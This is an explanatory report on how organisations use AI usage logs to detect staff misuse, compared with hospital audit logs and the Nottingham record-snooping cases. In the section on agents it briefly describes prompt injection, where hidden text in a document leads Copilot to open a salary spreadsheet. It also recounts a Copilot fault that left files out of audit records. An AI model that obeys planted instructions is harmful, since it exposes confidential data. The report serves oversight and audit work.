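# Usage logs and the detection of AI misuse inside organisations

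## The steps between a log entry and the detection of misuse

Many organisations that give their staff AI tools keep a usage log, which records who used the system, when and with which model. Some logs also include the text the person typed (the prompt), the files the system opened, the actions it took and the answer it returned. Managers and software vendors often present these logs as proof that the organisation oversees how its people use AI. *The Benefits of AI Audit Logs for Maximizing Security and Enterprise Value*, a page by the vendor Credal, makes the usual argument that firms need oversight because they cannot predict everything employees will do with these tools, and that a log lets them exercise it without watching anyone's screen. Cloudflare, a network security company, offers to store each prompt with its response, and says this gives security teams what they need to investigate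 incidents and prove compliance. In the trade press, TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs* tells chief information security officers that the logs are fast becoming essential.

Misuse, meaning the use of a system by an authorised person for a purpose the organisation forbids, can be fully logged and still go unnoticed for years. *Audit Trails* (1997), a bulletin from the US standards agency NIST, warned that even the best audit trail is "of limited value without timely review of the logged data". *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) asks AI companies two separate questions: whether they log all interactions with their internal models, and whether they apply anomaly detection (an automated search for behaviour that departs from the usual pattern) to those logs.

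### What a log can be good for

Logs can reveal misuse that nobody suspected, help investigators reconstruct a known incident, and deter people who know the system records them. Vendors tend not to distinguish between these uses in their claims, although each requires quite different things from the organisation.

NIST gives two examples of suspicious staff activity that audit trails can reveal. In one, a personnel clerk prints far more records than the average user, which might mean the clerk is selling them. In the other, an engineer makes heavy use of an outgoing modem in the week before quitting. The clerk's audit trail could reveal unsuspected misuse, provided someone compares clerks with one another. The engineer's case is closer to reconstruction, because the modem use only looks odd once the resignation gives someone a reason to check it.

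Reconstruction requires much less of the organisation, which only has to keep the log, protect it from tampering and be able to search it. NIST compares an audit trail kept for this purpose to an insurance policy, which nobody uses until something goes wrong. Cloudflare's promise about investigating incidents concerns reconstruction, and it is probably the strongest part of the vendors' case.

Deterrence is harder to judge. NIST asserts that users are less likely to get around a policy if they know a log will record it, but offers no data. In *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022) followed 444 staff at a large US academic medical centre whose monitoring system had flagged them for opening a patient's record without a work reason. The centre emailed 219 of them the same night to say that the system had identified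 the access. The other 225 received no email, and the centre postponed all discipline until the trial ended. Within seven months, 4 of the warned staff (2%) did it again, compared with 90 of the unwarned staff (40%).

Both groups were monitored in the same way, so the email presumably caused the difference. Whatever the staff knew about the log beforehand, it did not stop two in five of the unwarned group from repeating the offence. Some caution is warranted because the title calls the trial nonrandomized while the text describes random selection, and one of the three authors worked for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to records. Still, the gap is very large, and it suggests that people respond much more to signs that someone is looking than to the existence of a record.

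### Kinds of misuse

What a reviewer would have to spot depends on what the employee did. Four kinds of misuse cover most of the ground.

An employee can expose confidential data by pasting a client's document into a public AI tool whose provider may reuse prompts without restriction. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Loss of confidentiality in the information used as the Prompt* explains that the employee's firm then probably loses control of the information, which may cease to be confidential. The prompt contains the confidential material, so software can look for matches in it.

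An employee can use AI for work where the rules forbid it. A partner at KPMG Australia, the accounting firm, took an AI training course in July 2025 and uploaded its reference manual to an AI tool to answer an exam question. KPMG's internal monitoring detected this in August, according to International Accounting Bulletin, and the firm fined the partner more than A$10,000. Semafor's *Accounting giant KPMG fines partner for using AI to cheat* (2026) adds that the firm had caught dozens of other staff cheating on exams with AI. Uploading a training manual and asking a question about it is ordinary, and it was misuse here only because the question was part of an exam.

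An employee can use AI to harm other people. Infotrust, a security firm, lists attempts to manipulate images of colleagues among what investigators find when they review staff prompts.

Finally, an employee can misuse a privileged or less restricted model. This mostly concerns companies that build AI, where some staff can use "helpful-only" models, which lack the safety filters of the public product. Delaney and colleagues worry that insiders could use such models to develop weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. Testers send these models dangerous requests as part of their job, so an alarming prompt does not by itself show misuse.

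### Why hospital records are the comparison

Hospitals had to detect misuse by authorised users with broad access long before employers had AI prompts to log. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) notes that medical residents and students can change departments as often as once a week, and that an overly strict access rule can interfere with a patient's care, so hospitals tend to allow access, log what people do and hope to detect misuse afterwards. The logging is close to complete. *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* defines the audit log as covering every user interaction with the record system. Misuse seems to be rare. Denmark audits a random sample of its access logs twice a year and finds few cases, according to *Nationwide citizen access to their health data*, though such an audit counts only the misuse that auditors can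 recognise.

AI usage logs differ from record-access logs mainly in what an entry contains. Opening a record is a discrete event. In the University of Michigan system that Fabbri and LeFevre studied, an entry held a time, a user, a patient and a coded action, and a reviewer had to decide whether the user had a reason to open that patient's record. An appointment stored elsewhere in the database often provides the reason. A prompt is open-ended text, which may reveal the writer's purpose far more plainly than any access log could, or may reveal nothing, and there is usually no equivalent of an appointment record to check it against.

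### The chain as a formula

For a log to reveal an act of misuse that nobody has reported, four things have to happen in order:

chance of detection = c × f × r × j

- c is the chance that the log captures the act at all.
- f is the chance that a rule or model flags the entry, given that the log captured it. A flagged entry is an alert.
- r is the chance that a person reviews the alert, given that there is one.
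- j is the chance that the reviewer recognises the act as misuse, given that they look at it.

Each factor is conditional on the one before, so the factors can be multiplied, and the product cannot exceed the smallest of them. Engineers who protect nuclear sites reason in much the same way. Matter (2007), in *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, defines the effectiveness of a site's defences along a route as the chance that guards interrupt an intruder times the chance that they then stop the intruder, and rates the whole site by its worst-defended route.

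Here is an invented example. Suppose the log captures 70% of misuse, the software flags half of what the log captures, staff review one alert in twenty, and a reviewer recognises misuse 60% of the time. Then

0.7 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.0105

or about 1%. Out of 1,000 acts of misuse, the log captures 700, the software flags 350, somebody looks at 17 or 18, and the organisation finds 10 or 11.

Suppose the organisation buys a better logging product and captures everything. The chance of detection rises from 1.05% to 1.5%. If it instead leaves the logging alone and reviews half of its alerts rather than one in twenty, the chance rises to 10.5%. These numbers are made up, and their exact values don't matter. But the statement that "all prompts are logged" describes only c, and in a chain like this one, c is not the main obstacle to detection.

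Incomplete coverage can become the main problem when people have a choice of tools. Cloudflare's *Monitor prompts and responses* limits the review of prompts to supported applications, and to customers who have switched on decryption of network traffic. The "comprehensive audit trail" in Palo Alto Networks' *GenAI Prompt Logging* covers only the AI applications that the customer selects. An employee who knows this can use an application that isn't covered, for which c is zero. More generally, according to Matter, insiders' knowledge, access and authority typically let them bypass some of the defences.

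### Repeated misuse

A 1% chance per act sounds hopeless, but people who misuse a system often do it more than once. If each act is an independent draw, the chance of catching someone at least once in 50 acts is

1 − (1 − 0.0105)^50 ≈ 0.41

or about 41%. After a few hundred acts detection would be close to certain.

The 50 acts are probably not independent. Someone who uses a personal AI account for one forbidden task probably uses it for all of them, so the log misses all 50 acts for the same reason. Similarly, a flagging rule that does not match the first act will usually not match 49 near-copies of it. In the trial by Jiang and colleagues, 313 of the 326 repeat violations in the unwarned group involved the same patient as the first violation, so they were far from independent.

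We can easily calculate the resulting loss by keeping the invented numbers and assuming that some of the steps have the same outcome for all of a person's acts.

| Steps with the same outcome for every act | Chance of detection within 50 acts | Limit as acts continue |
|---|---|---|
| None (full independence) | 41% | 100% |
| Logging | 37% | 70% |
| Logging and flagging | 27% | 35% |
| Logging, flagging and recognition | 19% | 21% |
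| All four | 1% | 1% |

The right-hand column matters more than the middle one. If each act of misuse has an independent chance of being detected, everyone who persists is eventually caught, but if the same gap in detection hides all of a person's misuse, that person can continue indefinitely, which limits the share of misusers who are ever caught.

A complaint raises the chance of detection. If a patient or colleague names a suspect and a date, the investigator goes straight to the entry and no longer depends on the flag or the queue of alerts. Only c and j remain, so the chance of detecting a single act is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, compared with 1% without a complaint. Here the log serves as an aid to reconstruction. Fabbri and LeFevre report that hospitals commonly searched their logs by hand after a complaint or watched the records of famous patients. The Michigan system added more than 4 million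 entries in a single week, far too many for anyone to read.

### Base rates and false alarms

Reviewers examine so few alerts largely because most are false alarms set off by proper use. Precision is the share of alerts that are misuse, while the base rate is the share of all logged events that are misuse. Sensitivity is the share of misuse that raises an alert, which is f when measured on a log. The review rate is the share of alerts, or sometimes of all log entries, that a person examines. It equals r only if reviewers pick alerts without regard to how suspicious they look. A good ranking puts misuse near the top, which raises r above the review rate.

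Precision depends heavily on the base rate. Write b for the base rate, s for sensitivity and a for the false-alarm rate, the share of proper events that raise an alert. Bayes' theorem then gives

precision = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × a)

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) calculated what share of alerts would be real at a small computer installation with a million audit records a day and two break-in attempts, each affecting ten records. The base rate is therefore 2 in 100,000. With a sensitivity of 0.7 and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, 58% of alerts are real. If the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real, even if the detector misses nothing. Axelsson assumed these frequencies and was writing about break-ins, but the same calculation applies to misuse by employees.

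Published precision figures can be misleading when misuse is much rarer in practice than in the test data. Hoang (2026), in *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross-Provider Health Data Exchange*, tested simple rules on simulated record access and reported perfect sensitivity with a precision of about 0.85. In the simulation, 99 of the 500 sessions, or 20%, were improper. The reported precision implies roughly 17 false alarms among the 401 proper sessions, a false-alarm rate of about 4%. If misuse made up 1 session in 10,000, the same rules would produce more than 400 false alarms for every real case, and precision would fall below 0.25%.

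Few people would keep reading such alerts carefully. Axelsson expected that security officers would learn to ignore all alarms if precision was low, and mentions a piece of lore that the time to defeat ordinary burglar alarms is during the working day, when false alarms have made the guards lax. So raising one factor in the chain can lower another. Suppose the organisation in the invented example loosens its rules until they flag 90% of logged misuse instead of 50%, and this triples the number of alerts. With the same staff, the review rate falls from 5% to 1.7%, and the chance of detecting a given act drops from 1.05% to 0.63%.

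## What access logs and AI usage logs record, and what they miss

Log-based detection fails at the first step when an act leaves no entry. It can also fail later if the entry has too little detail for a rule to flag it or for a reviewer to tell whether the act was misuse.

### Hospital access logs

The core items in a hospital access log are the user, time, patient and action, the same four that the Michigan system recorded. US hospitals have had to collect audit logs since the 2005 Security Rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, according to *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care*.

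Standards bodies and researchers have suggested many more fields. In *Analysis of the quality of hospital information systems audit trails*, Cruz-Correia, Boldt and colleagues (2013) compared five published lists of fields with the needs of their own research. They ranked a field as essential if most of these six sources included it, important if two or three did, and optional otherwise. Here is an invented entry with their rankings.

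| Field | Value | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| User | mcosta | Essential |
| Date and time | 14 March 2026, 22:41:07 | Essential |
| Patient | 4471902 | Essential |
| Information opened | Psychiatric discharge letter | Essential |
| Start of session | 22:38:50 | Important |
| Computer's network address | 10.2.14.88 | Important |
| Patient's ward | Orthopaedics | Important |
| User's role | Nurse | Optional |
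| Reason for opening the record | (blank) | Optional |

A log entry shows that somebody using mcosta's account opened an orthopaedic patient's psychiatric letter late in the evening. The entry is equally consistent with mcosta checking the patient's medication before surgery and with mcosta looking up a former partner. A stated reason might help to distinguish the two, but only one of the six sources included a reason for opening a record. More included a reason for changing one. That makes sense if the aim is to keep records accurate, but someone who snoops usually doesn't need to change anything.

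The entry also can't show who was at the keyboard. If two nurses share a password, the log records the work of both under one name. The same happens when someone uses a computer that a doctor has left logged in. *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs* mentions open sessions as a source of error for researchers who use logs to measure working time. Open sessions matter more in an investigation, because an accused employee can say that somebody else used the computer.

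Extra fields can reduce this doubt. Cruz-Correia and colleagues recommend storing the computer's network address, which can reveal one user logged in at two computers at once. They also recommend recording whether the user logged out or the session timed out, since that can reveal a habit of leaving sessions open for others.

### Logs split among many systems

Laboratories, radiology departments and wards in a hospital often run separate systems, and each system may keep its own access log or none.

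Cruz-Correia and colleagues contacted eight Portuguese hospitals, and five took part. In January 2011 the researchers telephoned the people responsible for IT at four of them. Four hospitals sent seven audit trails in 2011 and 2012: three from patient-record systems, two from radiology information systems and two from systems that store medical images.

The five hospitals had about 21 information systems each on average, but each head of IT was sure of an audit trail in only one of them. The researchers knew of at least one more system with an audit trail at four of the hospitals. At one hospital, the IT staff had switched off the laboratory system's audit trail.

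Only three of the seven trails had all four essential fields, and many fields were empty. The share of values present ranged from 20% to 96%, and was 40% or lower in five trails. Four trails had no proper structure and seemed to be mainly files that programmers use for debugging. No trail distinguished summer time from winter time, which could leave an investigator unsure of the order of events on the night the clocks go back. Only one trail had enough data for the researchers to check whether the sequence of actions made sense, and 1.6% of its sessions recorded user activity after logout.

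Hardly anyone had noticed, because few people used the audit trails. The IT heads said people very rarely or never asked for them, and did not think it was their own job to control who looked at patient data. The only use any of them could recall was a check on whether emergency doctors had read the radiology reports before sending patients home.

This study is small, more than a decade old, and from a country that then had no law requiring complete audit trails, so its percentages probably don't apply to a large hospital today. Patient-record systems had better audit trails than radiology systems, however, and that difference may well have lasted. The researchers blame hospitals for not asking their suppliers for proper audit trails. Only one hospital had mentioned them in its requirements for new software. A hospital can truthfully claim to log every access to its main record system while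 staff read the same patient's scans through another system that logs very little.

### What workplace AI products record

The main AI products for employers keep event records, which show who used the system and when, and sometimes which files the system opened. They often store the prompts and answers separately, with different rules on who can read them and how long they are kept.

Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed* prints a sample event from Claude, the company's AI model. Slightly shortened, it looks like this:

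| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Time | 2026-04-10, 08:09:10 UTC |
| Type of actor | Signed-in user |
| Email address | user@example.com |
| Network address | 192.0.2.34 |
| Browser or app | Mozilla/5.0... |
| Type of event | Chat created |
| Chat | An identifier |
| Project | An identifier |

A reviewer learns even less from this entry than from the hospital one. It shows that someone started a chat, but not what the chat was about. To read the chat, the reviewer has to use the identifier to request it through another part of Anthropic's Compliance API, the interface employers' software uses to retrieve these records.

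Microsoft's event record contains more. For each exchange with Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and Teams, it lists the user, the time, the application, the model and any plug-ins. It also lists every file or email that Copilot opened to produce its answer, with the file's confidentiality label and whether Copilot read, created or modified it. This makes it quite similar to a hospital access log. The record contains only identifiers for the prompt and answer, plus a flag for attempts to get round the model's restrictions. Microsoft says it stores the text itself in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox, where compliance staff can search it.

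Employers look at both records through Purview, Microsoft's compliance portal, and often find the text missing. Bertram (2026), in *Troubleshoot Missing AI Prompts in Purview Activity Explorer*, goes through the possible causes:

- Auditing is off by default on Microsoft's small-business licences, and without it there is no record at all.
- Security Copilot and AI applications from other companies need a "collection policy" with an option to capture content. Microsoft notes that one of its own ready-made policies leaves this option unselected.
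- The person looking may lack permission. A compliance administrator can browse the events but needs a further role, Content Explorer Content Viewer, to read what people typed.

The last restriction seems sensible, since prompts can be very private, but it may prevent the person who notices a suspicious event from finding out what it was about.

OpenAI offers employers a feed of ChatGPT Enterprise logs, and its compliance interface covers conversations, uploaded files and the "memories" that ChatGPT keeps about a user. Google divides its records for Gemini in Workspace much as Microsoft does. Log events in the administrator's console show who used which feature, while Vault, Google's archive, can search conversations in the Gemini app.

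| Product | Event record | Prompt text | How long it lasts | Who can read the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | User, time, application, model, files opened | Separate copy in the user's mailbox | Employer's retention policy | Holders of the Content Viewer role; staff who run legal searches |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Time-stamped interactions, uploaded files, settings | Included in the conversation logs | 30 days in the log feed | Workspace owners and the tools they connect |
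| Claude Enterprise | Sign-ins, chats, files, administrators' actions | Separate request | Events: 6 years. Chats: employer's policy, or until the user deletes them | Holders of a key that an owner creates |

How much an employer can see of Claude's tool actions depends on the product. For Cowork and Claude Code, in which the model carries out longer tasks on a person's files or software, the employer can retrieve prompts, responses and the content of tool calls. However, Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* lists many exclusions, including prompts that staff send from their own programs with an API key and Claude Code sessions that run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Software developers are most likely to work in these ways, so the log probably records least about the staff with the most technical skill.

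### Deletion and gaps in time

The "30 days" in the table is a serious limit for an investigator who starts from a complaint, because the entry may already be gone. OpenAI tells customers who want a longer history to download the logs continuously and store them themselves. If an employer has not done this, the chat itself may still be in the employee's account, where OpenAI keeps it by default until the employee deletes it.

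Deletion by employees matters a great deal because those who misuse the system have the most reason to delete their conversations. When a user deletes a Claude chat, the interface still lists it, with the time of deletion, but no longer returns its content. Anthropic advises employers who need deleted chats to copy everything as it comes in. Microsoft lets an employer set a retention policy that keeps a deleted Copilot message in a second hidden folder until the retention period ends. If the policy only deletes messages, the message can disappear within days. OpenAI describes its log feed as "immutable" and "append-only", which should protect the entries from changes during the 30 days.

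Employers can also cause gaps in the logs. Claude's activity feed starts when the employer switches on the Compliance API. Anthropic does not add earlier events, except for certain records of access by its own staff. OpenAI released a new system for conversation logs in March 2026 and set 5 June as the date for removing the old one. Any employer whose software still used the old system would have stopped receiving conversations once it was removed.

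People can also snoop in a store of everybody's prompts. None of the seven Portuguese audit trails had a function for showing who had read the trail itself. The AI vendors do better. Anthropic's feed records each query to the Compliance API, and OpenAI logs requests to its interface. According to *New Audit Events Capture User Access to Purview Solutions* (Redmond, 2026), Microsoft has recently added audit events for access to Purview, though its announcement was very unclear.

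### Unapproved AI use

These logs don't help if employees use a different tool, such as a free chatbot in a browser tab or on their own phone, and surveys suggest that many do. In a 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, nearly half of the employees who used AI at work admitted to using it in ways that broke company policy, such as putting sensitive company information into public tools. More than half said they had hidden their use of AI and presented its work as their own.

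These figures are self-reported, and KPMG sells advice on AI. The survey also mixes several kinds of rule-breaking, some of which could happen in an approved tool with full logging. So we can't use it to estimate c, the share of misuse that the log captures. That would require finding a sample of misuse by other means and then checking how much of it the log recorded.

An employer's guess at c is likely to be too high, because people who know about the log can avoid it. If 90% of the prompts that staff write for work go through the approved assistant, c is probably below 90%. The log probably captures more of the misuse by careless users, who have no reason to switch tools.

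Employers can extend their logging to some of this traffic. Microsoft's tools can record that a user visited an AI website, and can capture what someone types into an unmanaged AI application in the Edge browser, though not the reply. For applications made by other companies, Microsoft charges by the number of records and keeps them for 180 days. Employers still cannot log AI use on a personal phone connected to a mobile network.

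### Entries with the important part missing

An approved product can also fail to log what it should. In early July 2025 Zack Korman, the chief technology officer of a software start-up, found that Copilot could summarise a file without the file appearing in the audit log. The user only had to ask Copilot to summarise the document without linking to it, according to *AI assistant*, a report by the German technology news site heise.

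Korman reported the fault to Microsoft, whose engineers began to reproduce it within days. By 10 July they had apparently started to fix it without telling him. In August Microsoft said that it would complete the update on 17 August. It declined to give the fault a public vulnerability number because it considered the fault "important" rather than "critical", and it told Korman that it did not plan to inform customers. The fault was older than Korman's report, since at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024 Michael Bargury, the founder of an AI company, had described problems with the logging of Copilot's file access.

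heise's headline accuses Copilot of having "falsified" logs, which is a little strong. Copilot still wrote an entry, but the entry did not name the file. In practice this may be worse than a missing entry. An administrator who compared the number of entries with the number of prompts would have found nothing wrong, and a rule that flags access to confidential files would have had no file to check.

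The fix seems to work. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2025) describes a test in which the writer asked Copilot to report what a document contained without linking to it or citing it. The audit record listed the files that Copilot had reviewed. The test covered one prompt in one organisation, but the prompt was close to the request that had caused the problem. The fix could not show which files staff had opened in the preceding months, and since Microsoft chose not to inform customers, many presumably still treat those logs as complete. heise reports no case of an employee exploiting the fault.

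Neither Korman nor Bargury found the Copilot fault through ordinary log review. To find such a gap, someone has to do something that should be logged and then look for the record. Bertram recommends roughly this for missing prompts, by sending a harmless message that contains a made-up code word and then searching for it. The same test, using a few awkwardly phrased requests for a test file, would probably have exposed the Copilot fault.

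### Agents acting under a person's account

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, such as searching folders, editing files and sending messages. It often uses the access rights of the person who started it, so a log designed around people may not clearly show whether the person or the agent took an action.

Anthropic's activity feed distinguishes six types of actor: signed-in users, API keys, administrators' keys, people who have not finished signing in, Anthropic itself, and directory software that synchronises accounts. It has no type for AI agents. If an agent acts through an employee's signed-in account, the event presumably appears under the employee's name. If a team builds an agent around a single API key, the entry shows only the key and a network address, so the employer has to work out which team member was responsible, as with a shared password.

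Microsoft's Copilot record has fields for an agent's name, identifier and version, which is a clear improvement, but it can still leave unclear why a file was opened. Suppose an employee asks Copilot to prepare for a meeting with a colleague, and the log shows that Copilot opened a spreadsheet of salaries. There are at least three possible explanations. The employee may have asked for the colleague's salary. Copilot may have found the spreadsheet in its own search because someone had set the file's permissions too loosely. Another document may have contained hidden text instructing Copilot to open the spreadsheet, an attack known as prompt injection. Microsoft's record flags injection attempts that its software detects, but the list of files doesn't show whether the employee asked for the salary or Copilot found the spreadsheet on its own.

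The prompt usually shows why a user made a request, which is the best argument for keeping its full text. Claude's session transcripts also include the agent's tool actions, but they omit the model's reasoning and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before the user types anything). A reviewer could therefore see that the agent opened a file nobody had mentioned, but might not be able to tell why.

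Long agent tasks make anomaly detection harder. An employee might write one sentence in the morning, and the agent might take several hundred actions by lunchtime. Each action can produce a log entry under the employee's account, at a speed and in an order that no person would choose. The detection system will then have to learn the user's normal pattern from a mixture of the person's actions and the agent's.

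### What the law requires

HIPAA's Security Rule requires hospitals both to keep logs and to examine them. Hospitals must have mechanisms that "record and examine" activity in systems that contain electronic patient information. A separate provision requires them to regularly review records such as audit logs and access reports. The rule does not define "regularly", or specify what share of entries a person should look at or what they should look for.

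The Security Rule also includes measures that help identify who was at the keyboard. Each user must have a unique name or number, but this doesn't identify the person if users share passwords. Automatic logoff is an "addressable" measure, meaning that a hospital can adopt an alternative if it documents why logoff would not be reasonable.

The rule applies to any system that contains or uses electronic patient information, so a hospital whose staff put patient details into an AI assistant presumably has to log and review that use too. However, in organisations that enable Anthropic's setting for HIPAA, Anthropic keeps transcripts of Cowork and Claude Code sessions on staff computers for only 30 days, compared with a default of six years elsewhere, so a hospital that wants to investigate an older session needs its own copy.

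The EU's AI Act is mainly concerned with keeping logs. Three articles apply to "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes software for selecting job applicants or evaluating workers:

- Article 12 requires that the system can automatically record events over its lifetime.
- Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
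- Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to do the same with the logs under its own control. It must also monitor how the system operates and report risks to the provider.

The monitoring duty in Article 26 is the closest these articles come to a duty of examination, but it concerns failures and dangers of the AI system, so an employer could satisfy it without ever checking whether staff misuse the system. A general assistant that helps people write emails is also not normally high-risk, so most of the prompts discussed here fall outside all three articles.

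These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, including employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

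## How snooping in hospital records is discovered

Logs sometimes reveal snooping that nobody suspected. But in the best-documented British case, the hospital searched its logs only because the victims' families asked who had opened the records.

### The Nottingham records

On 13 June 2023 Valdo Calocane killed three people in Nottingham and seriously injured three more. All six went to the emergency department of the Queen's Medical Centre, which belongs to Nottingham University Hospitals, an NHS trust with about 19,000 staff. The trust's medical director describes its record systems in the *First Witness Statement of Dr Manjeet Shehmar* (2026), written for the public inquiry into the attacks. Staff could open any record their role allowed without giving a reason. All five core systems kept a complete log of who had opened what, and a specialist team could search it by patient or employee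 name. One system warned users at login that all activity could be audited.

The hospital trust took no special steps to monitor the victims' records. It learned of a possible problem in October 2024, almost 16 months after the attacks. A solicitor for the bereaved families had written to a different trust, Nottinghamshire Healthcare, asking who had opened the records. Some of Nottinghamshire Healthcare's staff worked in the emergency department, so it asked the hospital trust whether any of them had done so. After a month of emails about what to search for, the hospital trust ran the search and replied on 20 November that none of them had.

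The answer was correct but did not reveal the snooping, because the question covered only the other trust's staff. The hospital trust did not run the audits that pointed to its own employees until Nottinghamshire Healthcare's medical director made a separate request to the hospital trust's Caldicott Guardian, the senior person responsible for patient confidentiality.

Even this discovery did not lead the trust to check whether staff had snooped on the survivors' records. According to Shehmar, it had not considered the possibility until solicitors for two of the survivors raised it on 21 March 2025, 21 months after the attacks. An initial check of the logs suggested that staff had looked at the survivors' records improperly too.

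The *Second Witness Statement of Dr Manjeet Shehmar* (2026) reports that the trust found 98 people had opened the dead victims' records. Initial fact-finding cleared 50, and the other 48 went to formal investigation. The trust also examined 164 people over access to the survivors' records, and by February 2026 it had cleared 79 and sent 60 to formal investigation. It repeated the search across all its systems because of a concern that the first audits had missed something.

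In May 2026 the trust announced in *Nottingham Hospitals confirms first outcomes of inappropriate access investigations* that it had dismissed 11 staff and given written warnings to 14 over the dead victims' records. By October the number of dismissals had risen to 15, according to One News Page's *More NHS staff sacked over attacks victims' records* (2026).

So at least 25 of the 98 people who opened those three patients' records, or about one in four, did so improperly. By contrast, when misuse is rare, only a fraction of a percent of general alerts may turn out to be misuse. If a hospital searches only the records of patients in the news, the base rate of misuse is far higher and the list of names is short enough for people to check. The trust began checking the victims' records every fortnight during its investigation, though it could have started in June 2023. By July 2025 these checks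 had found no further snooping.

The trust had reasons to expect snooping. Concerns in 2022 had led it to run a campaign reminding staff of the rules, and its data protection officer had been reporting such incidents to the audit committee since at least 2023. Many of the incidents involved one employee opening one record, such as a relative's. The trust was still waiting for software to monitor access and generate alerts when it announced the dismissals.

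### Other British cases

In July 2024 an attacker killed three girls and injured ten other people at a dance workshop in Southport. The hospital trust that treated some of the injured audited access to the victims' records within days and found that 48 staff had opened them without good reason, according to GB News' *Southport survivor 'devastated' after NHS workers accessed victims' hospital records without reason*, which cites the Health Service Journal. The trust seems to have acted without first receiving a complaint, and its search was much the same as the one Nottingham ran after 16 months.

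The patients did not learn of the result at the time. In *NHS England makes another privacy mess (and will hide abuses from patients)*, the campaign group medConfidential accuses the trust of hiding it until journalists found the paperwork, after the public inquiry into the attack had closed. medConfidential is a harsh critic of the NHS, but one survivor's shock at the news suggests that nobody had told her for a long time.

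*Electronic records confidentiality and data security*, an article in the British Journal of Nursing, describes an older case that also came to light through the system's own security reports. They showed improper access to a Newcastle hospital's patient records after a former England football manager had surgery there. The staff responsible were curious about their footballing hero.

It is unclear what prompted the search in three other cases from 2026:

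- In June a Cambridgeshire hospital began investigating about 40 staff who had opened a seriously injured child's record without good reason. Muncaster (2026), in *NHS Warns Staff Over Unauthorized Access to Patient Data*, does not say how the hospital found out.
- In September a trust in Suffolk and Essex suspended ten staff or removed them from duty over the record of Noah Woods, a three-year-old who had died, as The News International reported in *Ten NHS staff suspended after unauthorised access to medical records* (2026).
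- In the same month a Bristol trust was investigating whether at least five staff had improperly opened the record of Oliver McGowan, a teenager who died in 2016. Dean (2026), in *Investigation into NHS staff over access to teenager’s records*, reports that the trust had also contacted former employees to ask why they looked. Some of the entries could be up to ten years old.

An organisation may also prefer not to search. After police officers viewed footage connected with the Nottingham attacks, the inquiry heard that an officer had warned in an email that "if we start looking, there will be countless officers" who had looked without a policing purpose. A detective sergeant suggested auditing the systems, but a more senior officer rejected this as a "massive" task, according to Hello Rayo's *The Nottingham Inquiry has heard that a constable accessed ‘distressing’ footage*. It seems that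 police were reluctant to look for misuse partly because they expected to find a lot of it.

### What the regulators know

On 12 November 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, wrote to more than 200 senior leaders in the health service. It asked them to confirm personally that their organisations control who can see records, monitor for suspicious access, make the rules clear to staff and investigate suspected snooping. Leaders who had not reviewed these measures in the previous six months got three months to do so.

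Health organisations sent the regulator over 300 reports of unauthorised access between 1 January and mid-October 2026, about one a day, according to the ICO's *UK health sector warned to tackle medical record snooping* (2026). The figure excludes reports the ICO had yet to assess.

A leader's personal assurance is hard to evaluate. In September 2024 an executive in Nottingham could truthfully have told the ICO that the trust logged every access, could audit any record and warned staff about it. It would be more useful to ask how many cases of snooping the monitoring has found before anyone complained.

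In June, the regulator's *Curiosity is not an excuse* (ICO, 2026) called improper access rare and mainly a cultural problem, but described the recent cases as a worrying trend. Nicola Byrne, who advises the health and care system on confidentiality as England's National Data Guardian, is more cautious. Byrne published the report "Confidentiality Matters" on 30 November 2026. Byrne's team held interviews and workshops with Caldicott Guardians and with the information governance staff who deal with snooping in their organisations.

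In the National Data Guardian's *The difficult reality of inappropriate access to health and care records* (2026), Byrne reports that detection is often reactive, and that some incidents come to light only when a patient raises a concern or a colleague notices something wrong. Some organisations have software that flags suspicious access, but they often lack the time and expertise to check the alerts. As a result, they may know about only some of the snooping, and its true scale is unknown.

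The people Byrne's team spoke to are well placed to describe how cases reach them, but they can't know about the cases that never did. The study produced themes, nine in all, rather than counts, so we can't put a number on "often". Byrne presents it as a contribution to understanding, not a definitive answer.

The ICO and Byrne could both be right, since snooping can be rare as a share of all accesses and still affect many patients. The Michigan system records 4 million log entries a week. If 1 in 100,000 were improper, a rate invented for illustration, that would be 40 a week, or about 2,000 a year at a single institution.

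Employee snooping now accounts for 25% of all reported privacy breaches in New Zealand, according to the country's privacy commissioner, Michael Webster (Human Resources Director, *Privacy Commissioner flags lack of systems to stop 'creepy' employee snooping*, 2026). The figure covers every sector, not just health, and because it is a share of reported breaches, it would rise if organisations reported fewer lost laptops and misdirected emails. Webster believes the true figure is significantly higher because of under-reporting.

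Two of Webster's examples suggest that misuse gets reported when the employee contacts the victim. A delivery worker used a customer's address to ask whether she was single, and a health professional sent inappropriate messages to a young patient after opening her records. Both women knew something was wrong because of that contact, and would probably never have found out if the men had only looked at their information.

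### How long snooping can last

American hospitals have reported several cases in which one employee snooped for years. The table combines cases from Perez's undated trade article, *Need for Access Controls and Alerts Highlighted by Internal Staff Snooping Incidents*, with one from McCann's *EHR audit catches snooping employee* (2015). The last column is the number of patients divided by the number of months.

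| Organisation | Duration | Patients | Patients per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chadron Community Hospital | 5 years | 700 | 12 |
| Trios Health | 41 months | 570 | 14 |
| Beacon Health | 3 years | 1,200 | 33 |
| St. Charles Health System | 27 months | Not given | – |
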